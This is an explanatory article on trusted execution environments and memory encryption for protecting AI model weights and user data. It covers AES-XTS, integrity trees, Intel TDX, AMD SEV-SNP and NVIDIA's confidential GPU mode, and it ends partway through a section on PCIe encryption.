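# Trusted execution environments and memory encryption for AI workloads

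## What do trusted execution environments and memory encryption protect in an AI system?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor or accelerator that holds code and data that neither the rest of the machine nor its operator can read or alter. Memory encryption is one of the mechanisms that protect this area. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back. Confidential computing means running a computation inside a TEE that can prove its state to a remote user. This began on ordinary processors and since 2023 has also been available on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large AI models.

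Trusted execution environments and memory encryption protect data while a program is using it ("in use"). Companies routinely encrypt data on disks ("at rest") and on networks ("in transit"), but a program normally has to decrypt data before working on it, which leaves the data readable in the computer's memory. On a rented server, that memory belongs to someone else. Cloud companies mostly rent out virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that share one physical server, and a program called the hypervisor divides the server among them. Without special hardware, whoever controls the hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machines. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), counts this among the reasons customers with sensitive data have hesitated to move to the cloud.

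### Three parties and one server

A hospital might want an AI model to read patient records and flag dangerous combinations of drugs. The company that owns the model sells access to it but keeps the model itself secret. The company has no data center, so it rents a server with GPUs from a cloud provider. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the same three roles. The hospital is the data owner, the company is the model owner, and the cloud provider operates the machine.

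The hospital wants to keep the records, and the model's answers about them, secret from the model owner and the operator. The model owner wants to keep the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and architecture (the arrangement of its mathematical operations) secret from the hospital and the operator. The operator has no secret of its own in the computation, but it wants to be able to tell both customers truthfully that it cannot see theirs.

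A system can protect the weights and leave the hospital's records exposed, or the reverse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting weights and protecting records as separate design problems because the two reach the server by different paths. The model owner supplies the software that runs the model, and that software has to read the records. Unless the hospital can check what the software does with them, such as whether it keeps a log, the hospital still has to trust the model owner, even if the hardware shuts out the cloud provider.

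If the company installs its model on a server at the hospital, the hospital becomes the operator, and the weights need protection from the hospital.

### What lies in memory

When the hospital sends a record, network encryption protects it as far as the rented virtual machine. Software there decrypts the record, splits it into tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and copies them to the GPU, which already holds the model's weights. The GPU computes an answer and sends it back by the same route. Most of this computation is multiplying large matrices of weights and inputs, and ordinary arithmetic requires unencrypted values. So the hospital's private record and the model owner's secret weights must both be unencrypted on the GPU at the same time.

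| In memory | What it is | Whose secret |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that a model learned in training | Model owner |
| Prompts | The material a user sends, here patient records | Data owner |
| Activations | Intermediate results that each layer of the model passes to the next | Mainly the data owner |
| KV cache | Stored intermediate results for a conversation, from which the model continues it | Data owner |
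| Outputs | The model's answers | Data owner |
| Training datasets | The examples from which a model learns | Whoever supplied them |
| Gradients | For each weight, how a small change would affect the error on the current examples | Model owner and suppliers of data |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights and other training state, from which an interrupted run can resume | Model owner |

Model weights stay loaded for as long as the service runs, whereas a prompt passes through in seconds or minutes, and an attacker who copies the weights once has the whole model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the biggest models of mid-2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. A trillion weights at one byte each would need thirteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. A service of that size constantly passes data between chips, so that data would need protection as well as the memory.

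The KV cache needs protection because it can reveal the prompt. In a typical language model, the first layer's cache entries depend only on each token and its position, so someone who has the weights can work out which token produced each entry and recover the text, such as a patient's record. Gradients can also reveal a good deal about the training examples they were computed from. Checkpoints start in memory but end up on disk, where ordinary storage encryption has to protect them. Backups need the same protection, since an attacker can copy the weights from an insecure backup without breaking the hardware's defenses.

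### How a TEE keeps the host out

The usual definition of a trusted execution environment (TEE) comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. It requires that outsiders be unable to view or tamper with data in use inside the TEE, or tamper with the code that runs there. Outsiders include the host machine's operating system, hypervisor and administrators. In normal computing, the operating system protects programs from one another, but programs have no defence against the operating system. With a TEE, the host's software still schedules work and allocates memory, but the processor either blocks it from the protected area or shows it only encrypted data (ciphertext).

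The Confidential Computing Consortium promises only "a level of assurance", and says the goal is to make reaching the data not worth the operator's effort. It is disputed whether current products achieve this. ANSSI recommends them as an extra layer of defence but considers them too weak to stop a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. "Trusted" means only that users depend on these components, so a smaller trusted computing base is better. On an ordinary cloud server, the hospital depends on the processor, the host's firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware), the hypervisor, the host's operating system and everything inside the virtual machine. A flaw in any of these could expose the records. A TEE removes the hypervisor,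 the host's operating system and the host's startup firmware from the trusted computing base, but the hospital still depends on the chip, the chip's own firmware and the software inside the TEE.

With a trusted execution environment, users need to trust the cloud provider less, but they also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, as the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre observes in *Confidential computing* (2025). In practice, they still have to trust the provider to some extent. ANSSI points out that providers often put their own software inside the protected boundary, such as the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and that users frequently cannot inspect it.

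A TEE can be as small as part of one program, usually called an enclave, or as large as a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Confidential virtual machines matter most for AI because NVIDIA's protected GPUs work only in combination with one, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of those GPUs.

These protections help the hospital only if it can verify remotely that the server has a TEE and that the right software is running in it. It does this through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying itself and the software the host has loaded. As the host loads the software, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short value that changes if even one bit of the software changes. This hash is called the measurement. The processor puts the measurement into a report and signs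 it with a key that the hardware keeps from all other software and that the manufacturer has certified. If the signature is valid and the measurement matches the expected value, the hospital's computer sends the records over an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The operator can still load any software, as Costan and Devadas note of the early Intel design in *Intel SGX Explained*, but the user withholds the data if the measurement is wrong.

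The model owner relies on the same sequence. The host can read the initial software while loading it, so that software must not contain secrets. The weights arrive separately in encrypted form, and the model owner releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Encryption alone provides confidentiality, so anyone who reads the memory chips gets ciphertext. But an attacker who cannot read a value may still be able to change it. Integrity protection prevents or detects such changes. For the hospital, integrity matters as much as confidentiality, because a host that could alter the weights or the code could change the advice about a patient's drugs without reading any records.

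AMD (2020), in a white paper on its server processors, describes what an attacker can do without the key. The attacker can overwrite the ciphertext with junk, which makes the virtual machine read random values. A replay attack is more useful to the attacker, and involves recording some ciphertext and later putting it back in the same place. Many integrity checks do not catch a replay. A common kind stores a short tag, computed with a secret key, next to each piece of data. Old data with its old tag passes because both were genuine when the processor wrote them. Freshness is the further guarantee that nobody can put old data back.

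Suppose the virtual machine keeps a list in memory of the staff who may query patient records, and the hospital removes a dismissed employee from it. If the host saved the encrypted page before the change and the hardware does not guarantee freshness, the host can restore the old page and put the employee back on the list without decrypting anything.

AMD treats replay as an integrity problem and covers both with one rule. After a virtual machine writes the value A to memory location X, every read of X must either return A or raise an error, until the machine writes something else there. The rule must hold even if the host moves the page to disk or moves the whole virtual machine to another server in the meantime. Products differ in how far they enforce it and against which attackers. The Confidential Computing Consortium calls integrity, rollback and replay a grey area, which some vendors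 treat as in scope and others do not.

Fully homomorphic encryption keeps data unreadable to the server throughout processing, because the server computes on ciphertext without holding the key. A TEE decrypts the data inside the chip, which makes it fast enough for AI but requires users to trust the hardware. In 2025, the NCSC still found homomorphic methods too inefficient for general use.

### From enclaves to racks

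TEEs first appeared in mobile phones, and an industry standard formalised the idea in 2006. Phone designs such as ARM's TrustZone did not let a remote user check what was running. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), on sale from 2015, popularised TEEs that allow this check, which is called attestation. SGX enclaves were deliberately small so that there was less code to review. Costan and Devadas sketch a cloud service for medical images in which the enclave contains only the code that decrypts, processes and re-encrypts the images, while the code that receives and stores the encrypted files stays outside. They nevertheless concluded that SGX's guarantees had such serious gaps that a careful developer could not responsibly rely on it for remote computation. SGX was also awkward to use because developers had to split their programs in two, programs that needed a lot of memory ran slowly,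 and it did not support GPUs.

AMD instead put the boundary around the whole virtual machine, so existing programs could run unchanged. From 2016, its Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypted virtual machines' memory, and a 2017 extension also encrypted the processor's registers. Both assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious. The next version, SEV-SNP, assumes a malicious hypervisor and adds protection against tampering and replay by software. It arrived with AMD's 2021 server processors, according to Singh's AMD slides, *SEV-SNP Overview*. Intel followed with its own confidential virtual machines, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), in 2023.

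All of these protect only the processor and its memory. A GPU needs readable data in its own memory, and the host's software traditionally controls the GPU. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed changing the GPU's command processor, which receives instructions from the host, so that the host could not access a protected job. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) proposed HIX, a design that left the GPU unchanged. HIX moved the software that controls the GPU into an SGX enclave and altered the connection between processor and GPU so that the operating system could not reroute the traffic. It therefore did not protect against someone who physically tapped the connection or the GPU's memory. In tests, Graviton slowed workloads by 17 to 33% and HIX by 26% on average, but the benchmarks differed and both teams had to emulate the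 new hardware.

Only a manufacturer could build such changes into a commercial GPU, and NVIDIA's H100 was the first on the market to include them. NVIDIA opened the feature to early users in July 2023 and later announced general availability for virtual machines with a single GPU (NVIDIA, 2024). The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, which was followed by Blackwell and then Vera Rubin. NVIDIA counts Vera Rubin's confidential computing as the third generation and describes it as the first TEE to span a rack. That rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA lists it as in full production. The protection covers the CPUs, the GPUs and the fast NVLink connections between the GPUs, according to StorageReview's trade-press report *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims even for the H100. NVIDIA has published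 few technical details and keeps most of the relevant software closed, so Gu and colleagues had to piece the design together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic.

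## How does memory encryption in a server processor work?

A processor reads and writes memory in 64-byte pieces called cache lines. Suppose the software in the hospital's confidential virtual machine changes one field of a patient's record. The change first goes into a cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip, where the line stays unencrypted so the processor can compute on it. When the processor later needs that cache space for other data, it writes the line to the memory chips (DRAM). On the way, an encryption engine turns the 64 bytes of plaintext into 64 bytes of ciphertext, which cross the memory bus (the wires between processor and DRAM) and are stored in DRAM. When the software reads the record again, the line returns over the bus, and the engine decrypts it before it enters the cache.

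Intel places its encryption engine directly in the path to the external memory buses (Intel, 2026). AMD builds its engines into the memory controllers, the parts of the processor chip that operate the DRAM. Neither company's engines encrypt a GPU's separate memory.

In both designs, a cache line is encrypted only outside the chip. Inside the chip, the hospital depends on access checks that stop the host's software from reading the virtual machine's cache lines. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Intel engineers, treats encryption and access checks as independent mechanisms, so Intel could replace the encryption scheme without changing the access checks, and later did.

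One server runs many virtual machines, so the engine holds many keys and has to pick the right one for each line. Every memory request carries a label that identifies the key. AMD's label is the address space identifier (ASID) of the virtual machine, and Intel's is a KeyID, which occupies some of the upper bits of the physical address. The engine looks up the label in a table of keys that software cannot read.

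### The AES-XTS formula

The engines use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a cache line makes four blocks. The engine encrypts each block as follows:

C = E_K1(P xor T) xor T

- P is the plaintext block and C the ciphertext block, both 16 bytes long.
- E_K1 is AES encryption under the secret key K1.
- T, the tweak, is a 16-byte value that depends on the block's address. Intel's engine computes it by encrypting the physical address under a second secret key, K2.
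- xor compares two blocks bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying it twice with the same T restores the original.

To decrypt, the engine runs the steps backwards: P = D_K1(C xor T) xor T, where D_K1 is AES decryption.

The US standards institute NIST specifies AES in FIPS 197, for 16-byte blocks and keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. The formula above is the XTS mode, which IEEE 1619 specifies for disks and other block storage. In that standard, XTS encrypts the number of a storage unit under K2 and derives the tweak for each further block in the unit by a multiplication that takes little computation. In Special Publication 800-38E, NIST approves XTS for keeping data on storage devices confidential, but warns that it does not authenticate the data.

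Intel offers AES-XTS with 128-bit or 256-bit keys. AMD's Milan server processors use XEX, the construction on which XTS builds, with 128-bit keys, while Genoa and later processors use AES-256-XTS. According to AMD's guidance for software developers (2022), AMD's tweak also depends on the physical address and, since the second generation of EPYC server processors, has included a random value that the machine generates at boot.

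A toy version with blocks of 4 bits instead of 128 shows what the tweak does. Let T be 0011 at address A and 1100 at address B, and suppose that the cipher under K1 turns 1001 into 0110 and 0110 into 1111. The virtual machine writes the value 1010 three times:

| Write | P | T | P xor T | After E_K1 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To address A | 1010 | 0011 | 1001 | 0110 | 0101 |
| To address A again | 1010 | 0011 | 1001 | 0110 | 0101 |
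| To address B | 1010 | 1100 | 0110 | 1111 | 0011 |

The same value gives a different ciphertext at address B, so an observer cannot find equal values at different addresses by looking for equal ciphertexts. Moving ciphertext is also useless, because if someone copies 0101 from A to B, the engine decrypts it with B's tweak instead of A's and gets a meaningless value.

The first two rows are identical, however, because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. The formula has no input that changes from one write to the next, and the ciphertext takes up exactly as much space as the plaintext, which leaves no room to store one. This is usually tolerable for a disk, since a thief who steals one sees only a single version of each block, but someone who can watch a server's memory over time sees successive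 versions.

According to AMD's guidance, such an observer can tell without the key that a value did not change if its line's ciphertext stays the same after a write. An observer who knows that the software once stored a zero at an address can also recognize a later zero there, because the ciphertext is the same. Intel describes this as a separate dictionary for each 16-byte block, and some dictionaries are very short. For example, a block has only two possible ciphertexts if the only bit that ever changes is a flag for a penicillin allergy. AMD gives the example of an 8-byte secret with its first byte in one block and the rest in the next. The secret has 2^64 possible values, but if the other bytes in the first block are constant, that block has only 256 possible ciphertexts. Published attacks have used such dictionaries to extract cryptographic keys.

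Software can protect its data by adding the missing input itself. AMD suggests, for example, storing each 8 bytes of data next to an 8-byte counter that goes up with every write, so that the block never repeats. Intel adds that a random value helps only if it changes on each write, since a fixed one just makes the dictionary larger. The counter method doubles the memory the data occupies, which is practical for a cryptographic key but hardly for hundreds of gigabytes of model weights.

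### Integrity tags and counter trees

AES-XTS does not detect tampering. If someone flips one bit of the ciphertext, the engine decrypts that block to 16 unpredictable bytes and passes them on as if they were genuine.

The usual remedy is an integrity tag, or message authentication code (MAC), which the engine computes from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key, and checks when it reads the line back. If the tag is 8 bytes long, a forger's guess has a one in 2^64 chance of being correct. Tags of this size add 8 bytes to every 64 bytes of data, or 12.5%, so a server with 1 TB of protected data would need another 128 GB for them. The engine has to fetch the tags separately unless they are transferred with the data.

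A replay still passes this check. To catch it, the engine can keep a counter for each line, increment it on every write and include it in the tag. An old tag then fails against the new counter. But a server has billions of lines, far too many for their counters to fit on the chip, so the counters must also be stored in DRAM. An attacker can then restore the old counter along with the old line and tag.

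A counter tree solves this problem. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the one in the Memory Encryption Engine of Intel's first SGX processors. The paper's simplified example has four lines of data, each with a tag and a counter. The four counters are stored together in DRAM and have their own tag, which the engine computes using one more counter, called the root. The root never leaves the processor.

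Suppose an attacker puts back an old version of the hospital's staff list, with its old tag and old counter. The engine checks the line against the counter, and they match. Then it checks the group of counters against the root. The root has increased since the attacker made the copy, so this check fails even if the attacker also restores the group's old tag.

Before writing to memory, the engine verifies what is already there. Otherwise, it might compute a valid tag over a neighbouring counter that an attacker had rolled back. It then raises the line's counter and each counter above it, and recomputes the tags. If any check fails, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller. The machine then has to reboot with new keys, so an attacker gets only one guess at a tag per set of keys.

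The encryption in this design also uses the counter, so writing the same value twice to one address produces two different ciphertexts. An observer can still see which addresses the software writes to and when, and Gueron explicitly says the engine is not designed to hide this.

The real tree has more levels than the example. In Gueron's slides *Memory Encryption Engine* (2016), a 64-byte line of the tree holds eight counters of 56 bits and one 56-bit tag, which fill 504 of its 512 bits. Each level is one-eighth the size of the level below. Each line of data has a 7-byte counter and a 7-byte tag, which together take up 21.9% as much space as the data, not counting the upper levels of the tree.

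### Why server chips gave up the tree

The first SGX engine protected a region of 128 MB by default, including the integrity tree. This was enough for a password vault but far too small for a large language model. When Intel brought SGX to large servers, it raised the limit so that customers could put whole applications into enclaves. Intel gives the new limit as 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB on a two-processor server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues put the earlier limit at 512 MB in *TEE.fail*, while Intel has given 256 MB for an earlier Xeon platform.

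Johnson and colleagues identified two ways to extend the tree as protected memory grew from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 2,048. Storing more counters on the chip increases protected memory only in proportion, so the counters would have needed 2,048 times as much space. Adding a level to the tree multiplies protected memory by eight, so the tree would have needed four more levels (three give a factor of 512, four give 4,096). Each level takes up memory and can require another DRAM read before the processor can verify a line, which is why programs that used a lot of SGX memory were already slow. Caching parts of the tree recovers some of the lost speed, but Johnson and colleagues concluded that it was better to drop the tree and use AES-XTS, which leaves only a small encryption delay on each access.

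Dropping it also opened a gap against software that Intel had to close. On a complex server, two system addresses can map to the same location in DRAM. A malicious host could use such a pair, called an alias, to reach an enclave's memory through an address that the access checks do not cover. The old engine detected any changes made this way. Intel now uses one of the spare bits that server memory provides for error correction (ECC) to record whether an enclave wrote each line. If ordinary software reads an enclave's line, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the hardware treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The bit cannot catch aliases between two addresses inside the protected region, so trusted firmware checks for those at boot.

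Johnson and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison that the new scheme loses integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks, though it keeps all its guarantees against software attacks. It keeps data confidential against hardware attacks only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once. Chuang and colleagues, who have attacked these chips, call the change a step back. Intel has told them that no microcode update can alter the encryption engine in current processors.

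It may be possible to encrypt a large memory and also protect it against replay. *SecScale* (2024) proposes letting the processor use data before verifying it, and replacing the tree of counters with many smaller structures of tags. It reports that no proposal from industry or academia in the preceding three years had combined scale with replay protection on generic hardware at a modest slowdown.

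### How TDX and SEV-SNP protect memory

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both use deterministic encryption with one key per virtual machine. They differ mostly in how they restrict the host software's access to the ciphertext.

With TDX, Intel reserves a range of KeyIDs for confidential virtual machines. Only a special processor mode can use them, and that mode runs the TDX module, which Intel supplies and the processor authenticates. If the hypervisor tries to use an address with one of these KeyIDs, the processor rejects it. With SEV-SNP, the processor generates a random key when the host creates the virtual machine, and AMD's firmware installs it in the slot for that machine's ASID. The caches hold plaintext, so AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) requires the host to empty them before reusing an ASID.

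The host still decides how much memory each virtual machine gets, in units called pages, usually 4 KB each. The hardware therefore needs a record of each page's owner, or the hypervisor could give one page to two machines or swap two pages of the same machine. In TDX, the TDX module keeps this record. *TDX Module*, Intel's public web page on the software, lists a table that tracks physical page allocation and a set of tables that translate the virtual machine's private addresses. In SEV-SNP, the record is the Reverse Map Table. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption*, this table has one entry for each page that the host could assign to a virtual machine, and it ensures that each physical address corresponds to exactly one address inside a virtual machine.

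Both designs prevent host software from replaying an old line, but they do it differently. SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from overwriting a virtual machine's page. Intel's server hardware does not check ownership when software overwrites a full line, so the hypervisor can destroy the line. But the write also clears the ownership bit, so when the virtual machine next reads the line, it gets a fixed pattern and an error instead of data the attacker chose.

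These checks don't cover pages that the host moves to disk. AMD's firmware encrypts these pages with a separate key. It also records a tag for each page, along with its address and permissions, and checks them when the page returns to memory.

TDX has two modes. Logical integrity mode uses AES-XTS and the ownership bit, without tags. Cryptographic integrity mode adds a tag for each line, which the engine computes from the ciphertext, the tweak, the ownership bit and a secret key. The tag uses the function behind SHA-3, a family of hash functions that NIST specifies in FIPS 202. Intel's paper gives the tag's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. At 28 bits, a random forgery has about one chance in 270 million of passing, so the tag is far weaker than an 8-byte one. But it is short enough to fit into the ECC bits, so it takes up no ordinary memory and requires no additional trips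 to DRAM. Storing it there leaves less room for correcting memory errors, which makes the machine somewhat less reliable.

The tags help against Rowhammer, a technique in which software reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. They also expose a line moved from another address or another virtual machine. They contain no counter, so an old line with its old tag still passes the check. Intel says the mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores.

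AMD restricted reading of ciphertext later than Intel did. For years, a hypervisor could read but not change the ciphertext of a SEV-SNP virtual machine, and because the encryption was deterministic, this was enough to build the dictionaries described above. Wilke, in a University of Lübeck dissertation, contrasts this with SGX and TDX, which also prevent software from reading the ciphertext. According to AMD's security bulletin *SNPeek*, the company has added a feature called ciphertext hiding to its Zen 5 processors, which lets the hypervisor read only a constant value of all 1 bits.

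Ciphertext hiding is opt-in for the host's administrator, according to *[GIT PULL] KVM* (Christopherson, 2025), a request to add the feature to Linux 6.18. But the hospital, as the virtual machine's owner, can require it. AMD's firmware specification provides separate launch policy settings that require ciphertext hiding and AES-256-XTS, and the host cannot change either setting while the machine exists. If the owner leaves a setting at zero, the host may run the machine with or without that feature.

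The table compares the designs' protections against the host's software and against an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. The Intel rows give Intel's own claims, and the AMD rows follow from the mechanisms above. "Yes" covers only direct reading, altering or replaying of memory, not side channels or flaws in the chips.

| Design | Software: confidentiality | Software: integrity | Software: freshness | Interposer: confidentiality | Interposer: integrity | Interposer: freshness |
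|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX, with counter tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TDX, logical integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | No | No |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial | No |
| SEV-SNP | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial | No | No |
| SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | No | No |

Server versions of SGX have the same properties as TDX in the corresponding mode. "Partial" confidentiality against an interposer means that the encryption protects data from someone who sees each ciphertext once, for example by pulling out the memory modules and copying their contents, but not from someone who records the bus while the machine runs. Chuang and colleagues point out that ciphertext hiding doesn't prevent the recording attack, because it changes what the processor returns to the hypervisor, and the ciphertext still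 crosses the bus.

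## How is a GPU brought inside the protected boundary?

A confidential virtual machine's memory encryption covers only the processor and its DRAM. The virtual machine can still use an untrusted disk or network card by encrypting data before sending it, because these devices can store or transmit data without decrypting it.

A GPU needs the record in plaintext to compute on it. But Gu and colleagues point out that the host can snoop on and tamper with PCI Express (PCIe), the connection that carries data to the GPU. The virtual machine therefore has to check that the GPU is genuine and agree on encryption keys with it, and the GPU has to block the host's access to GPU memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode does this. In its simplest form, it assigns one whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine.

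Much of the design is undocumented. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed it on a server with AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs, one of which they assigned to a confidential virtual machine. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to log what the drivers sent to each part of the GPU. To study the closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, they replaced OpenSSL, the cryptography library CUDA calls, with their own version and recorded the calls. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

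This method shows what goes into and out of the GPU, but researchers have to infer what happens inside. For example, according to an NVIDIA talk, one security processor sets up confidential mode, but according to the patents, a different one does. Gu and colleagues could not tell which is right. They note that security is the same either way because both processors are inside the protected boundary.

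### Start-up

The host switches on the GPU's confidential mode, even though the design does not trust the host. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, describes how the host, or the server's management controller, writes the chosen mode to a small memory chip attached to the GPU and then resets the GPU. A dishonest host could leave the mode off, but the GPU's signed attestation report records the mode, so the hospital can check it before sending anything.

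After the reset, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor on the GPU chip, starts first. It runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and some boards have an additional chip that also checks this firmware. The GPU's firmware then erases the GPU's memory and registers. A lock blocks all access to the memory until the erasure finishes, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney, 2023). Without the lock and the erasure, a host could reset the GPU in the middle of a job and read whatever the last customer left in memory.

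Next, the firmware sets up a firewall before opening the PCIe connection. Normally, the host can access a GPU through windows of memory addresses. One window, called BAR0, leads to the control registers, which hold the GPU's settings and status, and others lead to the GPU's memory. In confidential mode, the firewall hides most of the registers and blocks the host from most of the memory. NVIDIA leaves a few registers visible so that the host can still manage the GPU, for example by resetting it.

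Gu and colleagues tested how much the firewall hides. They wrote a program that acts as an attacker on the host and reads all 16 MB of BAR0, four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads. They ran it with confidential mode off and on:

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

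The firewall hides nearly everything that was readable before. NVIDIA has not published what the remaining 1,042 fields contain, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them reveals something about a customer's work. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain them. The program only read the fields and did not test which registers the host can still change, which matters just as much for integrity.

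According to Nertney, confidential mode also blocks other ways into the GPU. It disables JTAG, a hardware debugging port, and limits what the server's management controller can read to the general health of the card. It also turns off the performance counters, which programmers use to find slow code, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Developers who need the counters can select a mode called devtools, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

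### Session keys

The remaining steps begin when the confidential virtual machine starts and loads NVIDIA's driver. The driver supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The driver places this firmware in ordinary memory that the host can read and change, and tells the FSP where to find it. The FSP copies the first part into the GPU, verifies NVIDIA's signature and runs it. That part then loads and verifies the rest. If the host changes the firmware, the signature check fails.

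NVIDIA designed another processor, SEC2, specifically for confidential computing. It checks and decrypts commands from the virtual machine and erases memory that programs have finished with. An NVIDIA engineer wrote on the company's forum that the GSP starts SEC2, but Gu and colleagues could not observe this because it happens inside the GPU.

The driver and the GSP then agree on a secret under an industry standard called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret number even if someone reads all their messages. In the textbook version, both sides know a prime number p and a base g:

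- The driver picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p (the remainder after dividing g^a by p).
- The GPU picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p.
- Each side raises what it received to the power of its own secret, and both get g^(ab) mod p.

With p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3, the driver sends 4 and the GPU sends 10. The driver computes 10^4 mod 23 and the GPU computes 4^3 mod 23, and both get 18. The host sees 23, 5, 4 and 10. It could find the secrets by trial and error with numbers this small, but no known method on today's computers is fast enough for numbers of the size used in practice.

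The host relays these messages, so it could try to answer in the GPU's place. The virtual machine therefore also checks a certificate that ties the session to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

From the shared secret, the two sides derive 44 keys:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 2 | Commands from the driver, and the replies |
| GSP | 2 | Memory transfers between the driver and the GSP |
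| GSP | 2 | Reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 4 | Work sent to SEC2, with one key for encrypting and one for signing at each of two privilege levels |
| SEC2 | 2 | Commands to erase memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data, with one key per direction and privilege level for each of eight engines |

The two privilege levels are user mode, where the CUDA software runs as part of an application, and kernel mode, where the operating system and its drivers run. The number of keys depends on the driver version. Gu and colleagues found that an earlier driver signed its erase commands with one of SEC2's general keys. Newer versions have two keys for signing erase commands, one of which is not yet in use.

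The virtual machine now fetches and checks the GPU's attestation report. If the report passes, the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready, and CUDA programs can run.

The keys last only as long as the driver stays loaded. If the driver unloads, the GPU must be reset before it allows a new session. The reset erases the GPU's memory, so the model owner would have to load the weights again. Nertney therefore tells users to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded even when nothing is using the GPU.

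### The protected memory region

Most of the GPU's memory becomes what NVIDIA calls the compute protected region, which the host's software cannot access. The GPU uses a small part of memory outside this region for data that is already encrypted, such as queued commands.

The GPU also confines its compute engines, which do the matrix multiplications, to the protected region. An attempt to read or write elsewhere causes a fault, so a bug in the model's code can't leave a readable copy of a patient's record where the host could fetch it. Data crosses the boundary through copy engines, which move blocks of memory and have their own encryption hardware. They encrypt data leaving the region, and decrypt and check data entering it.

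### The path of one prompt

Suppose the hospital sends a patient's record to a model on an H100. The model's weights are already in the GPU's protected region, having arrived by the same route that the record now takes:

1. The record reaches the confidential virtual machine over an encrypted network connection. Software there decrypts it and splits it into tokens. The tokens are plaintext in the processor's caches, and in DRAM they are encrypted under the virtual machine's memory key.
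2. The CUDA software in the virtual machine encrypts the tokens again, this time under a copy engine's host-to-device key for user mode. It puts the ciphertext in the bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the virtual machine shares with the host. The virtual machine's memory key does not cover this buffer, so the session key is its only protection.
3. The copy engine reads the ciphertext from the bounce buffer over PCIe. It is still encrypted under the same key.
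4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and writes the tokens to the protected region as plaintext.
5. The CUDA software tells the GPU to run the model. These instructions also have to cross PCIe encrypted, probably under one of SEC2's user-mode keys.
6. The compute engines process the tokens with the weights, all in plaintext. The KV cache stays in the protected region, also as plaintext.
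7. A copy engine encrypts the model's output under its device-to-host key for user mode and writes it to the bounce buffer. The CUDA software checks it and decrypts it into the virtual machine's private memory, where the memory key protects it again.
8. The virtual machine turns the output into text and sends it to the hospital over the encrypted network connection.

The keys given for steps 2, 5 and 7 are partly inferred. Gu and colleagues saw the closed CUDA software fetch these keys from the driver, and their modified OpenSSL library recorded the software using them. But they could not follow each piece of data through the closed software, so they call their account of which key protects which data "reasoned speculation". Their account for bulk data is consistent with NVIDIA's own description, since Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe the same sequence of encryption, bounce buffer and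 copy engine without naming the keys. The evidence is weaker for the instructions in step 5, because Gu and colleagues say only that SEC2 may fetch and decrypt them.

They also found that some of the information that accompanies the data, such as the state of command queues, crosses in readable form.

### Encryption on the PCIe connection

For data that crosses PCIe, NVIDIA uses AES in a mode called GCM, with 256-bit keys. It encrypts each 16-byte block of a message as follows:

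C_i = P_i xor E_K(IV, i)

- P_i is block number i of the message, and C_i is its ciphertext.
- E_K is AES encryption under the session key K.
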